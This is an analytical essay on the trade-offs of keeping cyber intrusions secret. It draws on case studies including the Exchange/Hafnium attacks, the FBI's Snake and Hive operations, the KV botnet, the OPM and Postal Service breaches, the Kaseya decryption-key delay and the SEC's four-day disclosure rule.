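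Well-timed secrecy also helped against APT10. According to Columbia SIPA, the accounting firm PwC coordinated the release of its 2017 report on the group with victims and security firms, so that they could remove the hackers from many networks at once. APT10 had to start again in those networks but was working normally about ten weeks later. *A sliding scale of secrecy*, a later paper on cyberattacks between Iran and Israel in 2020–21, offers a framework for why states choose publicity or silence, but it does not measure how intruders react.

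### The rush before the Exchange patch

None of those cases shows an intruder speeding up its theft because it expected to lose access. The nearest example is the mass attack in 2021 on Exchange, Microsoft's email software, which tens of thousands of organisations ran on their own servers. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) gives most of the dates:

- *3 January:* Intruders are already exploiting unknown flaws in Exchange, as the security firm Volexity later establishes.
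- *5 January:* DEVCORE, a research firm in Taiwan, reports two flaws to Microsoft.
- *27 January and 2 February:* The Danish firm Dubex and then Volexity tell Microsoft that intruders are using such flaws against their clients.
- *18 February:* Microsoft confirms to DEVCORE that it plans to publish a repair, or *patch*, on 9 March.
- *26–27 February:* A small, targeted campaign turns into a worldwide one, and intruders install hidden programs on every vulnerable server they can reach.
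- *2 March:* Microsoft publishes the patch a week early and blames a Chinese state-backed group that it calls Hafnium. Beijing rejects the charge.
- *5 March:* Intruders have compromised at least 30,000 organisations in the United States.

The intruders sped up while the flaws were still officially secret. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak, which may have come from a security or government partner or an independent researcher, either deliberately or through a separate breach. Microsoft could give 82 security firms advance notice of a patch, though not every firm heard about every flaw. An executive at the security firm Proofpoint said the attackers behaved almost as though they knew they were running out of time, which is consistent with a leak but does not prove one.

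Hafnium may also have guessed from technical signs. Dubex told SearchSecurity that it had stopped an attack on a client in January before any harm was done, and an intruder that is shut out can suspect that somebody has understood its method. But a guess by Hafnium does not explain why ESET saw five more spying groups using the same flaws from 28 February. A leak or some exchange between the groups therefore seems more likely than a guess alone.

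Risky Business points out that the first attacks began two days before Microsoft received DEVCORE's report, so a leak of the report could explain the surge but not those first attacks. DomainTools noted signs that the attacks might go back to November 2020, before DEVCORE had found the flaws. Someone else may have found the flaws independently, or intruders may have had access to DEVCORE's research.

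The attacks increased again after 2 March, this time because the patch showed attackers the flaw it repaired, which they could use against anyone who had not installed it. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 judged that several more groups, with varying motives, joined in over the following days. On 9 March, 100,000 of the world's 400,000 Exchange servers still lacked the patch. These new groups had no existing access to lose. Their attacks are a reason to be careful about publishing a flaw, but they are little evidence of how an intruder reacts when a victim announces a breach.

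In late February, the intruders mostly seized access. A hidden program installed before the patch kept working after it, so owners who fixed the flaw still had to find and remove the program. Defenders who expect an intruder to rush should therefore look for new footholds as well as missing files.

### Which intruders a tip-off makes worse

The premise is strongest for a state-backed group that has spare tools and footholds in a network whose owner can't see much of it. Mandiant's investigations and APT10's later behaviour both suggest that such a group will change whatever the defenders reveal they know about, and stay. Even in this case, the evidence supports only weeks of secrecy while the victim prepares an eviction. The evidence for avoiding partial measures that the intruder could notice is at least as strong as the evidence for keeping the breach out of the press.

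The case for secrecy is weaker for groups like APT29, which sometimes kept using tools after they had been publicly described, and for a victim that can find and close every route within hours. An intruder that is stealing something valuable quickly may well speed up if warned, but leaving it alone also lets the theft continue, so it is better to cut it off without warning. If the intruder has already copied what it came for, a warning cannot make that theft larger, and secrecy protects only the evidence and the chance to see what the intruder does next.

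## What have takedowns and arrests gained from secrecy?

In May 2023 the FBI sent commands to a Russian spying program called Snake that made it disable itself. The FBI had spent years studying Snake's traffic, apparently without the Russians realising how much of it the FBI could read. A victim that found Snake and deleted it immediately would have cleaned only one computer. Operations like this are the best evidence that secrecy helps, although some needed much less of it than others.

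### Snake

The US government attributes the Snake malware to a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service, the FSB. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41*, FBI agent Forry (2023) told a judge that the unit had used Snake since about 2004, on hundreds of computers in at least 50 countries. Most of the computers served only as relays. A file stolen from a foreign ministry might pass through infected computers in the United States on its way to Russia, so the ministry's defenders would see a connection to an ordinary American address.

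Snake disguised its messages as normal web traffic and encrypted them in two layers. But each copy of the program kept a file with some of the keys and the addresses of other infected machines, usually four and at most ten. Some owners gave the FBI physical access to their computers, so FBI specialists could study the program there. The Russian programmers had also put a short label in every disguised web message, and its value rose predictably from one message to the next, so the FBI learned to recognise Snake from two or three messages.

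Each infected machine could then lead investigators to others. Forry describes seven American victims as a sample:

| Victim | How the FBI found the infection | What the owner did |
|---|---|---|
| A, about 2016 | Its address was in the file on another infected machine | Allowed a scan, then monitoring |
| B, about 2018 | Snake traffic with A | Allowed a scan, then monitoring |
| C, January 2020 | Snake traffic with B | Allowed monitoring |
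| D, 2018–22 | Snake traffic with A, B and others | Allowed a scan, then monitoring |
| E, 2017 and 2021–22 | Earlier evidence, then traffic with D | Allowed a scan but refused monitoring |
| F, 2020–21 | Snake traffic with A | Had closed and discarded the computer before the FBI's warning in about 2022 |
| G, early 2022 | Snake traffic with A | Refused to cooperate |

The FBI warned all seven victims and still carried out its operation in 2023. Four of them agreed to leave Snake running under observation, which makes the surveillance easier to defend than if it had been kept secret from them. Victims who tried to remove Snake didn't always succeed. The FBI contacted Victim E in 2017, but four years later its computers were still exchanging Snake traffic or had started again. Snake often came with a tool that recorded keystrokes, so the Russians could steal a password and use it to return.

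A relay owner's consent doesn't cover the people whose files pass through the relay. Between 2015 and 2017, the FBI watched traffic between an American relay and the foreign ministry of a NATO country. The Russians were trying to copy what they believed were internal United Nations and NATO documents from the ministry. From 2017 to 2020, the FBI watched what looked like attempted bulk theft from another NATO government. Forry does not say whether the FBI warned either government. Both may have known, since allied governments took part in the wider monitoring, but the affidavit doesn't show that silence towards them was necessary or that they agreed to it.

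#### How PERSEUS worked

The FBI used what it had learned to build a program called PERSEUS, which impersonated another copy of Snake. It first sent a suspected machine the opening of a Snake exchange, including that machine's own authentication code. A clean computer treated this as an ordinary request, such as one to load a web page, but an infected one gave a reply that only Snake gives. PERSEUS could then complete the login and send commands that the Russians had built into Snake. These commands stopped Snake and made it overwrite vital parts of itself, without affecting the owner's files.

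The FBI planned to do this on about 8 May 2023 to eight computers in the United States, while foreign governments dealt with machines in their own countries. Forry argued that cleaning the computers one by one could warn the Russians, who might damage the remaining machines or study the operation and strengthen Snake against it. She asked the court for permission to delay notice of the search for up to 30 days after the operation.

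On 3 March, more than nine weeks before the planned date, the FBI had confirmed that four of the eight were infected. Forry said the FBI would notify the owners afterwards, but did not say whether it had already warned any of them. The Russians could have kept recording the passwords of any owner who didn't know during those nine weeks.

By then, security firms had publicly described Snake many times, and the FSB had responded by upgrading it. But the takedown required the FBI to keep secret its ability to pose as one of the Russians, who could otherwise have changed the codes or the protocol and made PERSEUS useless. Forry doesn't say when the FBI first acquired that ability, so an outsider can't tell how much of the theft happened after the FBI could have stopped it.

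According to the Justice Department, the takedown did not repair the flaws that had let the Russian hackers in or remove any other tools they had installed, and the hackers could still use stolen passwords. The department notified the computers' owners and published technical details so that others could search for Snake. It credited the victims who had allowed monitoring, and announced no arrests.

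### The Dutch inside Cozy Bear

In the summer of 2014, hackers from the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, broke into a network in a university building near Red Square in Moscow. According to de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*, the network belonged to Cozy Bear, the Russian group also called APT29. The Dutch could follow the group's operations and took over a security camera in the corridor. They compared pictures of the people entering the room with photographs of known Russian spies and concluded that Russia's foreign intelligence service ran the group. Their access lasted between 1 and 2.5 years.

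This account rests on six anonymous American and Dutch sources. The AIVD declined to respond, and Satter and Corder reported that the Dutch interior minister would not address it either. One part, the fight for the State Department's network, has support from a named official. ThinkProgress reported that Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), described it as "hand-to-hand combat".

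That fight began in November 2014, after Cozy Bear used stolen logins to enter the unclassified part of the network. The Dutch alerted the NSA's representative at the American embassy in The Hague. For the next 24 hours the Russians tried to reach their programs inside the department through one control server after another. The Americans knew from the Dutch where the servers were and cut off each in turn.

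This was the "whack-a-mole" that the five-country advisory warns against, except that the defenders could see where the intruder was moving. The Russians plainly knew that somebody had found them in the State Department and was evicting them, but they didn't know that somebody was also watching them in Moscow.

By the time they were evicted, the Russians had already sent a White House employee an email that appeared to come from the State Department. He entered his login details on a fake page, and the Russians used them to reach servers that held some of President Obama's email.

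#### Watching the intruder at home

The Dutch were in a very different position from the appointment-software company, which had to leave an intruder on its own servers to watch it. If investigators had access to the intruder's control server instead, the company could evict the intruder on the first night and phone all forty hospitals. The investigators could still see where the intruder went next, without having to leave any victim exposed.

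Access of this kind is a separate reason for silence, because one source can provide warnings about many victims and stays useful after one network is clean. It is also easily lost. De Volkskrant notes that even a different firewall can cut it off. An intelligence service may therefore want to hide how it learned of an intrusion for years after the victim has announced it.

Protecting a source is usually no reason to keep the victim ignorant, because investigators can say which machine to examine without saying how they know. But a warning can be so precise that it reveals its source. If the victim blocked a server address before the intruder had used it, the intruder might conclude that somebody had read its plans. Investigators could delay the warning until the first connection, or give the victim a broader list of addresses to block, but either choice would make the warning less useful.

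American officials later told journalists that a "western ally" had helped fight the hackers in the State Department's network. According to de Volkskrant's dates, the Dutch had lost their access by about the beginning of 2017, before Ledgett spoke publicly that March, so his remarks probably didn't end it. The remarks did anger the Dutch services, which became more cautious about sharing intelligence. That caution could leave the next victim worse off, even if the old access had already ended.

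A secret source also achieves little if nobody acts on what it reveals. The Dutch saw Cozy Bear attack the Democratic Party in 2015 and alerted the Americans, who took months to understand the warning. The Dutch access did not prevent the theft of thousands of emails, but it did supply evidence of who was responsible, which matters for diplomacy and later investigations.

### Hive and the secret decryption keys

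In its operation against Hive, a criminal group, the FBI tested whether it could help victims while staying hidden. Hive leased out *ransomware*, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Its customers, known as affiliates, also stole data and threatened to publish it.

The FBI was inside Hive's systems from late July 2022 until January 2023. Bryan Smith, who headed the bureau's section for criminal cyber operations, said in The Record's *Knocking down Hive* (2023) that FBI agents operated like a Hive affiliate and generated decryption keys themselves. They began sending keys at once because they didn't know whether the access would last an hour or a week. *Justice Department Thwarts 'Hive' Ransomware Scheme* (Schmitz, 2023) repeats the official totals of more than 300 keys for victims under attack and more than 1,000 for earlier victims. In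 a few cases, Smith said, the FBI warned a victim early enough to remove Hive before it encrypted anything.

In the American Hospital Association's *Hacking the Hackers*, Justin Crenshaw, who supervised the case, described how the agents protected the secret. Before handing over a key, they asked the victim not to reveal that it had one or that it came from the FBI. They helped the victim restore its files, then asked for technical traces of the attack, which they used in the investigation. Helping more victims gave the FBI more evidence but also increased the risk that someone would reveal the secret.

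So many people knew the secret that it is surprising it lasted. If each of 300 victims had independently had a 1-in-200 chance of letting Hive find out, the chance of at least one leak would have been 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. The victims may have been more discreet, or Hive may have been inattentive. The victims also had a natural cover story, since a company that stops negotiating over a ransom may have restored its files from backups. Crenshaw admitted that the access lasted longer than the FBI had expected.

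#### What the keys saved

The Justice Department claimed that the keys had spared victims $130 million in ransoms. *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks on the Disruption of Hive* gives three examples: $10 million for a food company, $5 million for a Texas school district and $3 million for a Louisiana hospital. The total counts what Hive demanded, and some victims would have refused to pay or negotiated a lower price. But it leaves out the cost of lawyers, repairs and lost business, which is why Smith considered it conservative. Crenshaw described a European hospital that had been almost completely offline and restored its operations nearly the same day it received the keys. The hospital told the FBI that this had probably saved lives.

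Hive kept attacking people while the FBI stayed hidden. One victim in Florida was hit about 15 days before the takedown, and a decryption key can't retrieve stolen patient records. Staying hidden therefore allowed some harm that the FBI's help couldn't undo. SC Media (2023) said it was unclear why the FBI acted in January. Garland said at the press conference that investigators had only recently located the servers they needed to seize, according to Gizmodo's *The FBI Hacked and Infiltrated a Ransomware Gang for Months*. If so, an earlier announcement would have ended the supply of keys and left the criminals with their servers.

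The seizure shut down Hive's websites and two servers in Los Angeles, but officials announced no arrests. Crenshaw acknowledged that Hive's members could still work with other ransomware. The keys were probably a more certain gain than the seizure, and the FBI distributed them while the operation was still secret. It had learned from the 2021 attack on the software company Kaseya, when it drew criticism for waiting several weeks to help victims unlock their networks (Tucker and Bajak, 2023).

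Ransomware is an unusually favourable case for secrecy, because a decryption key undoes much of the harm. When a spy has copied someone's personnel file, investigators can only warn that person. But investigators in a similar position to those in the Hive case could give that warning privately too, with the same request to keep quiet.

### The KV botnet

A *botnet* is a group of hijacked devices that an intruder controls. The Chinese group Volt Typhoon used one called the KV botnet to disguise where its hackers were working. It consisted largely of old home and small-office routers that Cisco and NetGear no longer updated. A hacker in China could connect through a router in Texas and look like a local user.

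On 6 December 2023 a judge approved the plan set out in the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* (2023). The FBI would use the botnet's own commands to identify infected routers in the United States, order the malicious program to delete itself, and change settings to make reinfection harder. It could repeat this for 14 days. The FBI also asked to delay notifying the owners for up to 60 days, because the hackers might destroy evidence or alter the program if they learned of the plan.

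The hackers noticed quickly anyway. Lumen, a telecommunications company, saw them working for eight hours straight on 8 December, nearly ten hours the next day and another hour on 11 December, according to Defense One's *How the FBI hamstrung a Chinese hacker group* (2024). They contacted about 3,000 internet addresses as they tried to rebuild. By early February the main part of the botnet was inactive, while a second part still worked but had lost at least half of its devices in a month. The FBI may not deserve all the credit, because Lumen's *KV-Botnet* reports changes in the hackers' behaviour in the weeks after the company publicly described the botnet.

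The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China* reports that the Chinese state-sponsored hackers running another botnet also tried to stop the FBI from disrupting their network of more than 200,000 devices, but failed. Investigators therefore have good reason to fear that an intruder will use any advance warning of this kind of operation. If the FBI had contacted the owners of the KV routers one at a time, the hackers could have reinfected some routers before other owners had reset theirs.

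This argument applies to the days before and during the removal, but it is much weaker for the weeks that followed. The hackers were already trying to rebuild on 8 December, and Paganini (2023) wrote about Lumen's public findings on 14 December in *China-linked APT Volt Typhoon linked to KV-Botnet*. The government did not announce its operation until 31 January, 56 days after the warrant. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* explains that restarting a router would undo the FBI's protection and leave it open to reinfection. An owner who had heard nothing about the operation might have restarted their router over Christmas.

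US and allied agencies publicly described Volt Typhoon in May 2023, more than six months before the FBI removed the group's program from the routers, so the operation didn't depend on hiding the group's existence either.

### Takedowns that began with publicity

In two earlier operations, the government told the public before it acted. The first, in 2021, targeted hidden programs that Hafnium had left on Exchange servers. The second, a year later, targeted Cyclops Blink, a botnet that US officials attributed to Russian military intelligence. In The Record's *FBI, DOJ defend 'offensive' actions against Chinese, Russian operations*, Bryan Vorndran, then head of the FBI's cyber division, said public advisories and direct notices to victims had reduced the infections to about 7–9% of the original number. The FBI waited until then to obtain warrants and remove the rest.

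Adam Hickey of the Justice Department called such removals "operations of last resort". He said that if agents knocked on every victim's door, the hackers would find out and change their tools. By Vorndran's figures, though, more than nine in ten victims had dealt with the infection before the FBI acted. Secrecy mattered for the rest, who often couldn't find the affected device or didn't know they had one.

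The balance depends on whether owners can act on a public warning. An Exchange administrator could install Microsoft's patch and search for the hidden program. Snake was much harder to find, and many people with an old router will never read a security advisory. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had reset routers across the United States that Russian military intelligence had hijacked to steal passwords and email. Brett Leatherman, Vorndran's successor, said that "sounding the alarm wasn't enough". Even then, officials have reason to keep the date and method of a removal quiet for a short time, but they don't need to hide the threat.

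### Charges when nobody can be arrested

Investigators may also want silence while they prepare criminal charges. At Berkeley an arrest was realistic because the trail led to West Germany, whose authorities cooperated. Russian and Chinese intelligence officers normally cannot be arrested while they stay in their own countries. American investigators had watched FSB officers run Snake from a building in Ryazan and knew the nicknames of its main developers, but this did not bring anyone to court.

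Charges can still be useful because they name the people responsible, set out some of the evidence, and put defendants at risk of arrest if they travel to a country that extradites to the United States. Some of the groups the Columbia students compared also went quiet after US charges, though this is uncertain evidence that the charges deterred them. Tucker and Bajak found that arrests and prosecutions had done little to hinder ransomware criminals, who at least sometimes leave their home countries.

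These benefits are a poor reason to keep victims uninformed for long. An indictment of someone who will never stand trial has much the same effect if it comes a few months later, but a person whose password was stolen needs to know right away. Prosecutors need time to preserve evidence before an intruder can erase it, but once they have copied a server's contents, warning victims doesn't put that copy at risk. Silence would be easier to justify if a suspect had a ticket to a country willing to make the arrest. Investigators could then name the date on which the silence would end.

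## What has waiting cost the victims?

While investigators wait, the watched intruder can steal more, people nobody has warned can be harmed and, less obviously, a second intruder can get established in the same network unnoticed. A shorter wait does not reduce these three harms equally. Officials had to answer to Congress after breaches at the US personnel office and the Postal Service and after the ransomware attack on Kaseya, so both their reasons and the criticism are on record.

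### Two intruders at the personnel office

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on federal employees, and in 2014 it also held the background investigation files of people who needed a security clearance. That March, the Department of Homeland Security told OPM that somebody was stealing data from its network. The Daily Herald's *Missed opportunities to stop OPM cyber breach spelled out* describes suspicious streams of data leaving between 10 p.m. and 10 a.m. OPM did not announce the breach. With help from the FBI, the NSA and others, it watched the intruder for about two months to learn how they moved around.

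The fullest public account is *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the Republican majority staff of the House Oversight Committee. They complained that OPM answered slowly and did not preserve all the relevant evidence, so they relied partly on documents from OPM's contractors and interviews with the contractors' employees. They called the watched intruder X1 and the one OPM had missed X2.

X1 kept stealing while investigators watched. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), X1 copied documents about the computer systems that held the background files. A witness who had worked on the response said some of these documents might contain account names, machine names or network addresses, which would help anyone trying to get the files. Investigators later found traces of related activity from November 2013, so X1 may have taken some of the documents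 before March.

On 7 May, X2 logged in with the credentials of a contractor that worked on background investigations. X2 then installed malicious software and created a backdoor. OPM was still following X1, which was getting close to the background files. Krebs on Security (2016) reported that OPM decided to act after seeing X1 install keystroke loggers on several database administrators' computers. The loggers could soon have given X1 the administrators' passwords.

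OPM carried out the eviction, which it called the "Big Bang", on 27 May. Its staff reset administrators' accounts, created new accounts for users whose old ones X1 had compromised, and took the affected machines offline. This removed X1, but X2 had established its foothold twenty days earlier, and nobody knew to look for it.

X2 reached sensitive servers in June and copied the background files in July and August. In December it took personnel records from an Interior Department data centre that held them for OPM, and it appears to have taken fingerprints around 26 March 2015. OPM noticed only in April, after a contractor reported traffic to a web address registered to "Steve Rogers", Captain America's real name. In the 343 days since logging in, X2 had taken the personnel records of 4.2 million people, the background data of 21.5 million and, according to SecurityWeek, the fingerprints of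 5.6 million.

#### Did the watch cause the loss?

Jeff Wagner, who ran OPM's security operations, defended the timing of the eviction. He said that by late May the risk of removing X1 too early had passed, and the danger was now in leaving it there too long. This was a reasonable judgement about X1, since OPM had learned enough to remove it and acted when X1 tried to get the administrators' passwords.

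Jason Chaffetz, the committee's Republican chairman, thought OPM should have secured its data in March and then "pulled the plug", Dark Reading reported. He called the later theft preventable. But evicting X1 in March would not by itself have stopped X2 from logging in with a working password on 7 May. The committee's timeline also dates the first activity linked to the theft of the background files to December 2013, before OPM was watching anybody.

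A case study by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence concludes that multi-factor authentication would have stopped X2 from keeping its access to OPM. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a card. OPM required only 1% of its users to have identity cards for logging in, according to Nextgov's *Chaffetz details where OPM went wrong, warns about future* (2016). Encrypting the files might not have helped. Andy Ozment, a senior cybersecurity official at Homeland Security, said intruders with valid credentials could have read encrypted data anyway.

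The majority staff also blamed OPM's weak security. They wrote that OPM could have significantly delayed the theft, and potentially prevented it, with basic controls and a faster rollout of advanced security tools once it knew what the hackers wanted (quoted in FedSmith, 2016). The committee's Democrats refused to support the report. According to JD Supra's summary of their memo, they objected that the report neglected the role of contractors, for whom the government's security requirements were inadequate. Weak logins and poorly supervised contractors would have been just as dangerous if OPM had evicted X1 on the first day.

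Watching X1 may still have made X2's work easier. The documents X1 copied would have been useful to X2 if the two were working together. *The OPM hack explained* says people generally assume they were, but that doesn't prove X2 used the documents. Watching an intruder also gives defenders a reason to put off stricter logins, because the intruder would notice the change, though nothing in the committee's timeline suggests that OPM delayed them for this reason.

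A long watch can also make defenders too confident. In the earlier calculation with ten footholds, 42 days of watching cut the chance of missing one to 4%. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that a second intruder is in the network, and that recordings of the first never reveal it. The chance that somebody remains after the eviction is then 1 − 0.96 × 0.8, or about 23%, and further watching cannot bring it below 20%. *The OPM hack explained* describes much the same mistake. OPM's technical leaders were so sure they had beaten X1 that they skipped measures that would have helped them detect X2.

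X2 carried out all the large thefts after 27 May, when OPM no longer had to worry about alerting X1. OPM probably lost some of the documents because it watched X1 instead of evicting it. But it would probably have lost the files X2 stole even if it had evicted X1 in March, because its logins were weak and it could see too little of its own network.

#### What the silence added

For most of the year after X2 copied the background files, OPM could not have warned anyone because it did not know they had been stolen. It discovered the intrusion on 15 April 2015 and told the public about the background files on 9 July, so it could have deliberately kept quiet for at most 85 days. OPM informed Congress within a week of classifying each theft as a major incident. It told the public about the personnel records six weeks after classifying that theft, and about the background files seven weeks after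 classifying the other. The government did not finish sending initial notices to the 21.5 million people affected until December.

An earlier warning would have helped some victims more than others. Someone whose Social Security number was in the files could have frozen their credit, but someone whose fingerprints were stolen could not have replaced them.

OPM could also have said more in July 2014, when press reports forced it to admit that an intruder had taken some material. It said that the intruder had taken no personal information, and did not disclose that the stolen documents were about the background-investigation systems. X2 was copying the files from those systems that summer. A franker statement might have led other agencies to ask how well OPM was protecting their employees' files while some could still be protected.

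### Sixty days at the Postal Service

On 11 September 2014, the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, warned that four Postal Service servers were sending unauthorised traffic out of the network. Two months later, about 800,000 current and former employees learned that an intruder had taken their names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. Randy Miskanic, the Postal Service executive who took charge of the response in October, gave Congress a detailed chronology. His *Statement of Randy S. Miskanic* (2014) makes it possible to compare what investigators knew with how long employees still had to wait:

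| Date in 2014 | What investigators knew | Days until employees heard |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September | Four servers were sending unauthorised traffic | 60 |
| 7 October | Somebody had copied a large encrypted file out of the network | 34 |
| 16 October | The file might contain employees' personal details | 25 |
| 28 October | The intruder had compromised those details, but perhaps not removed them | 13 |
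| 4 November | The intruder had copied and removed them | 6 |

In mid-September, before anyone knew what the intruder was doing, the Postal Service's inspector general told its chief security officer to take no action, which ruled out scanning the network, resetting passwords and disconnecting machines. Investigators put monitors on the four suspect servers within days, but didn't have the tools for finding other affected machines installed until 2 October. They then identified 29 more servers. So for about three weeks, the Postal Service ran many of the risks of leaving an intruder in place to watch them, but could see little of what the intruder did outside the original four servers.

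Miskanic's chronology does not show when the intruder copied the employees' file, so an outsider cannot tell whether evicting the intruder sooner would have prevented the theft.

Miskanic defended the delay at a House subcommittee hearing (House Oversight Committee, 2015). Blake Farenthold, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, said that when he saw something strange coming out of a computer at home, he unplugged it. Miskanic replied that investigators first had to learn how far the intrusion had spread. They feared the intruder would embed itself more deeply and interfere with mail delivery. Investigators eventually found about 100 affected machines, so unplugging the first four would have left the intruder with most of its access.

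In October the FBI and US-CERT both advised against early repairs and public notice for the same reason. Miskanic also had practical reasons for waiting. The Postal Service wanted its credit-monitoring supplier to be ready before hundreds of thousands of people called. It also could not yet tell them what had been taken, because the intruder had encrypted the stolen file and investigators had to reconstruct its contents. They confirmed the theft on 4 November, cleaned up the network the following weekend and told employees on Monday, 10 November.

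Uncertainty explains only part of the delay. Miskanic also wrote that the risk that the intruder would cause more damage was enough reason to postpone any announcement until after the first stage of the clean-up. Even if investigators had confirmed the theft in mid-October, employees would apparently still have had to wait.

#### Lynch's objection

Stephen Lynch, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, objected that the agency would "decide based on your own interests" when to tell people that somebody had their Social Security numbers. He argued that knowing about the theft was the best defence, because employees could then watch their savings and credit cards. He wrongly believed that the Postal Service had known since 11 September that the intruder had opened the employees' file. Miskanic answered that none of the four servers contained it. But Lynch's argument is persuasive from 16 October,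 when the agency's leaders heard that the stolen file might contain employees' details. They could have told employees about that possibility, though doing so might have alerted the intruder more than three weeks before the eviction.

Lynch also saw a bad incentive. Customers can leave a company that loses their data, but he called postal workers "a captive audience" and could see no negative consequence for the Postal Service, which would give it little reason to hurry.

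Partial notice was also harder for the Postal Service than for the appointment-software company, which had only forty hospitals to phone, because nobody can warn 800,000 people in confidence. The Postal Service briefed the White House on 20 October and congressional staff two days later. Elijah Cummings, the full committee's senior Democrat, praised it for being open with Congress. But the briefings did not help the employees, because only they could freeze their own credit. According to Lynch, even their unions received no notice. A confidential briefing for a few union leaders would have given employees' representatives a say in the timing, at some risk of a leak.

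Nine days after the announcement, Miskanic had seen no evidence that anybody had used the stolen employee data for identity theft. That is reassuring, but it was early, and a Social Security number stays useful to a thief for much longer than the year of free credit monitoring the Postal Service offered. He would not say in public who the intruder was, so it is unclear whether fraud or espionage was the greater risk to employees.

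### The key that Kaseya's customers needed

Kaseya is a Miami company whose software other firms use to manage their clients' computers. Just before the Fourth of July weekend in 2021, the Russia-based criminal group REvil spread ransomware through that software. The attack infected 54 of Kaseya's clients directly, and the company estimated that it infected 800 to 1,500 businesses in all, according to Packet Storm's *FBI reportedly withheld ransomware key from business for 3 weeks*.

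The FBI gained access to REvil's servers and obtained a key that could unlock the victims' files, but withheld it for nearly three weeks. Schneier on Security's *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key* quotes the *Washington Post*'s explanation that the FBI was planning an operation to disrupt REvil and did not want to tip the group off. Other agencies agreed, and a government assessment had found the harm less severe than officials first feared. The victims included schools and hospitals, and analysts estimated that releasing the key immediately could have saved millions of dollars in recovery costs.

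REvil went offline on 13 July, before the FBI could act. Tech Newsday's *FBI Withheld REvil Decryption Key, Victims Left Panicking* (2021) reports that the FBI released the key eight days later. Kaseya could not tell the *Post* how many of the 54 clients were able to use it.

#### What the FBI told Congress

At a U.S. Senate hearing in September 2021, Senator Gary Peters asked FBI Director Christopher Wray about the delay. Wray said a key needed a lot of testing, and engineers then had to build a tool to use it. He added that the FBI made such decisions with other agencies and that "maximizing impact is always the goal". When Peters asked whether he meant the key had not been ready during those three weeks, Wray declined to discuss an open investigation.

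Some testing was sensible, since a faulty tool might damage the files it was meant to recover. But after Kaseya received the key, it asked the security firm Emsisoft for a new decryption tool and released it the next day, according to MSSP Alert. Emsisoft already knew REvil's software well, so the FBI might have taken longer on its own, but it could presumably have asked Emsisoft for help too. Building and testing a tool therefore probably doesn't account for most of the three-week delay.

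In November, the FBI's Bryan Vorndran gave the House Oversight Committee a fuller defence. MeriTalk reported that the agencies had sought the widest benefit from the key. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Vorndran compared the decision to giving a loved one a long treatment that causes "a little discomfort" but eradicates the disease. But patients can normally agree to a treatment or refuse it, and the FBI had not offered Kaseya's customers that choice.

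Representative Jim Langevin compared the situation to arson, telling Wray that police may have a valid reason to protect the evidence in a burning business, but that nobody would suggest leaving the fire to burn. SC Media reported that Wray again emphasised testing and would not discuss the details of the case.

#### How quickly a key loses its value

The FBI could not have known that REvil would disappear, and it would be unfair to judge its original decision only by the outcome. A successful operation might have spared more businesses than the key could rescue. But a decryption key becomes less useful every day, because victims restore their backups, rebuild their systems or pay.

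Suppose 1,000 businesses lost their files on 2 July, and each day 10% of those still without them recovered in some other way. About 314 (1,000 × 0.9¹¹) would still have needed the key on 13 July, when REvil vanished, and about 135 on 21 July. These figures are invented, but if the real number fell in a similar way, the last eight days of waiting are the hardest to defend, because the key could help fewer businesses each day and the FBI had already lost its target. The FBI may have expected REvil to return, but Wray did not give the Senate that reason.

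In the later Hive case, the FBI gave victims keys while it was still hiding in the group's systems. This would have been harder with Kaseya, because REvil had attacked so many businesses at once and would probably have noticed if they had all recovered together. The FBI could still have helped a few hospitals first and asked them to be discreet, as it later asked Hive's victims.

In November 2021, the Justice Department announced charges against two people connected to REvil and the recovery of more than $6 million in ransom payments. House Oversight Committee chairwoman Carolyn Maloney noted this progress in *Cracking Down on Ransomware* (2021), but she did not credit it to the decision to withhold the key.

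### What a shorter wait would have changed

Evicting a watched intruder earlier limits what that intruder can still take, if the eviction works. It might have saved some of the documents X1 took from OPM. A victim that wants to keep watching can get part of the same benefit by first moving its most valuable files out of reach. The amount of data stolen is a poor guide to the danger, because a few manuals can show an intruder how to reach millions of records.

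Speed is less useful against an intruder nobody has seen. OPM needed to look for any suspicious login, including one with a contractor's valid password, and to keep looking after the Big Bang. Investigators who ask a victim to leave an intruder in place should make sure somebody keeps searching the rest of the network, because the staff will naturally give most of their attention to the intruder they know about.

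Some warnings go out of date much faster than others. A hospital may have only hours to change a stolen password before an intruder uses it, while freezing credit can be worthwhile years after a theft. For most of Kaseya's customers, the useful period was probably days or weeks. Lynch wanted the Postal Service to tell employees as soon as it knew that an intruder had compromised a file with their Social Security numbers, and he said Congress might have to require this.

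## Which official rules allow silence, on what grounds and for how long?

Lynch thought Congress might have to set a deadline for telling people that an intruder has their data. American companies already have a deadline for telling investors about an intrusion. Under a 2023 rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, a listed company must announce a serious cyber incident within four business days. Customers and the intruder can read the announcement too, so the rule has an exception for when the announcement itself would be dangerous. The government has explained in some detail when that exception applies.

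### The four-day rule

The company announces the incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public filing. The four days begin when the company decides that the incident is *material*. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* explains this as serious enough that a reasonable investor would want to know about it. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details that would hinder its response.

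The SEC's disclosure deadline starts when a company decides that a breach is material, not when it discovers the intruder. The SEC expects that decision without unreasonable delay, but a company may reasonably need some weeks if it doesn't yet know what the intruder copied.

The company can postpone the filing if the US Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, finds that filing would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The department's guidelines, *Material Cybersecurity Incident Delay Determinations* (Department of Justice, 2023), explain how it makes this decision.

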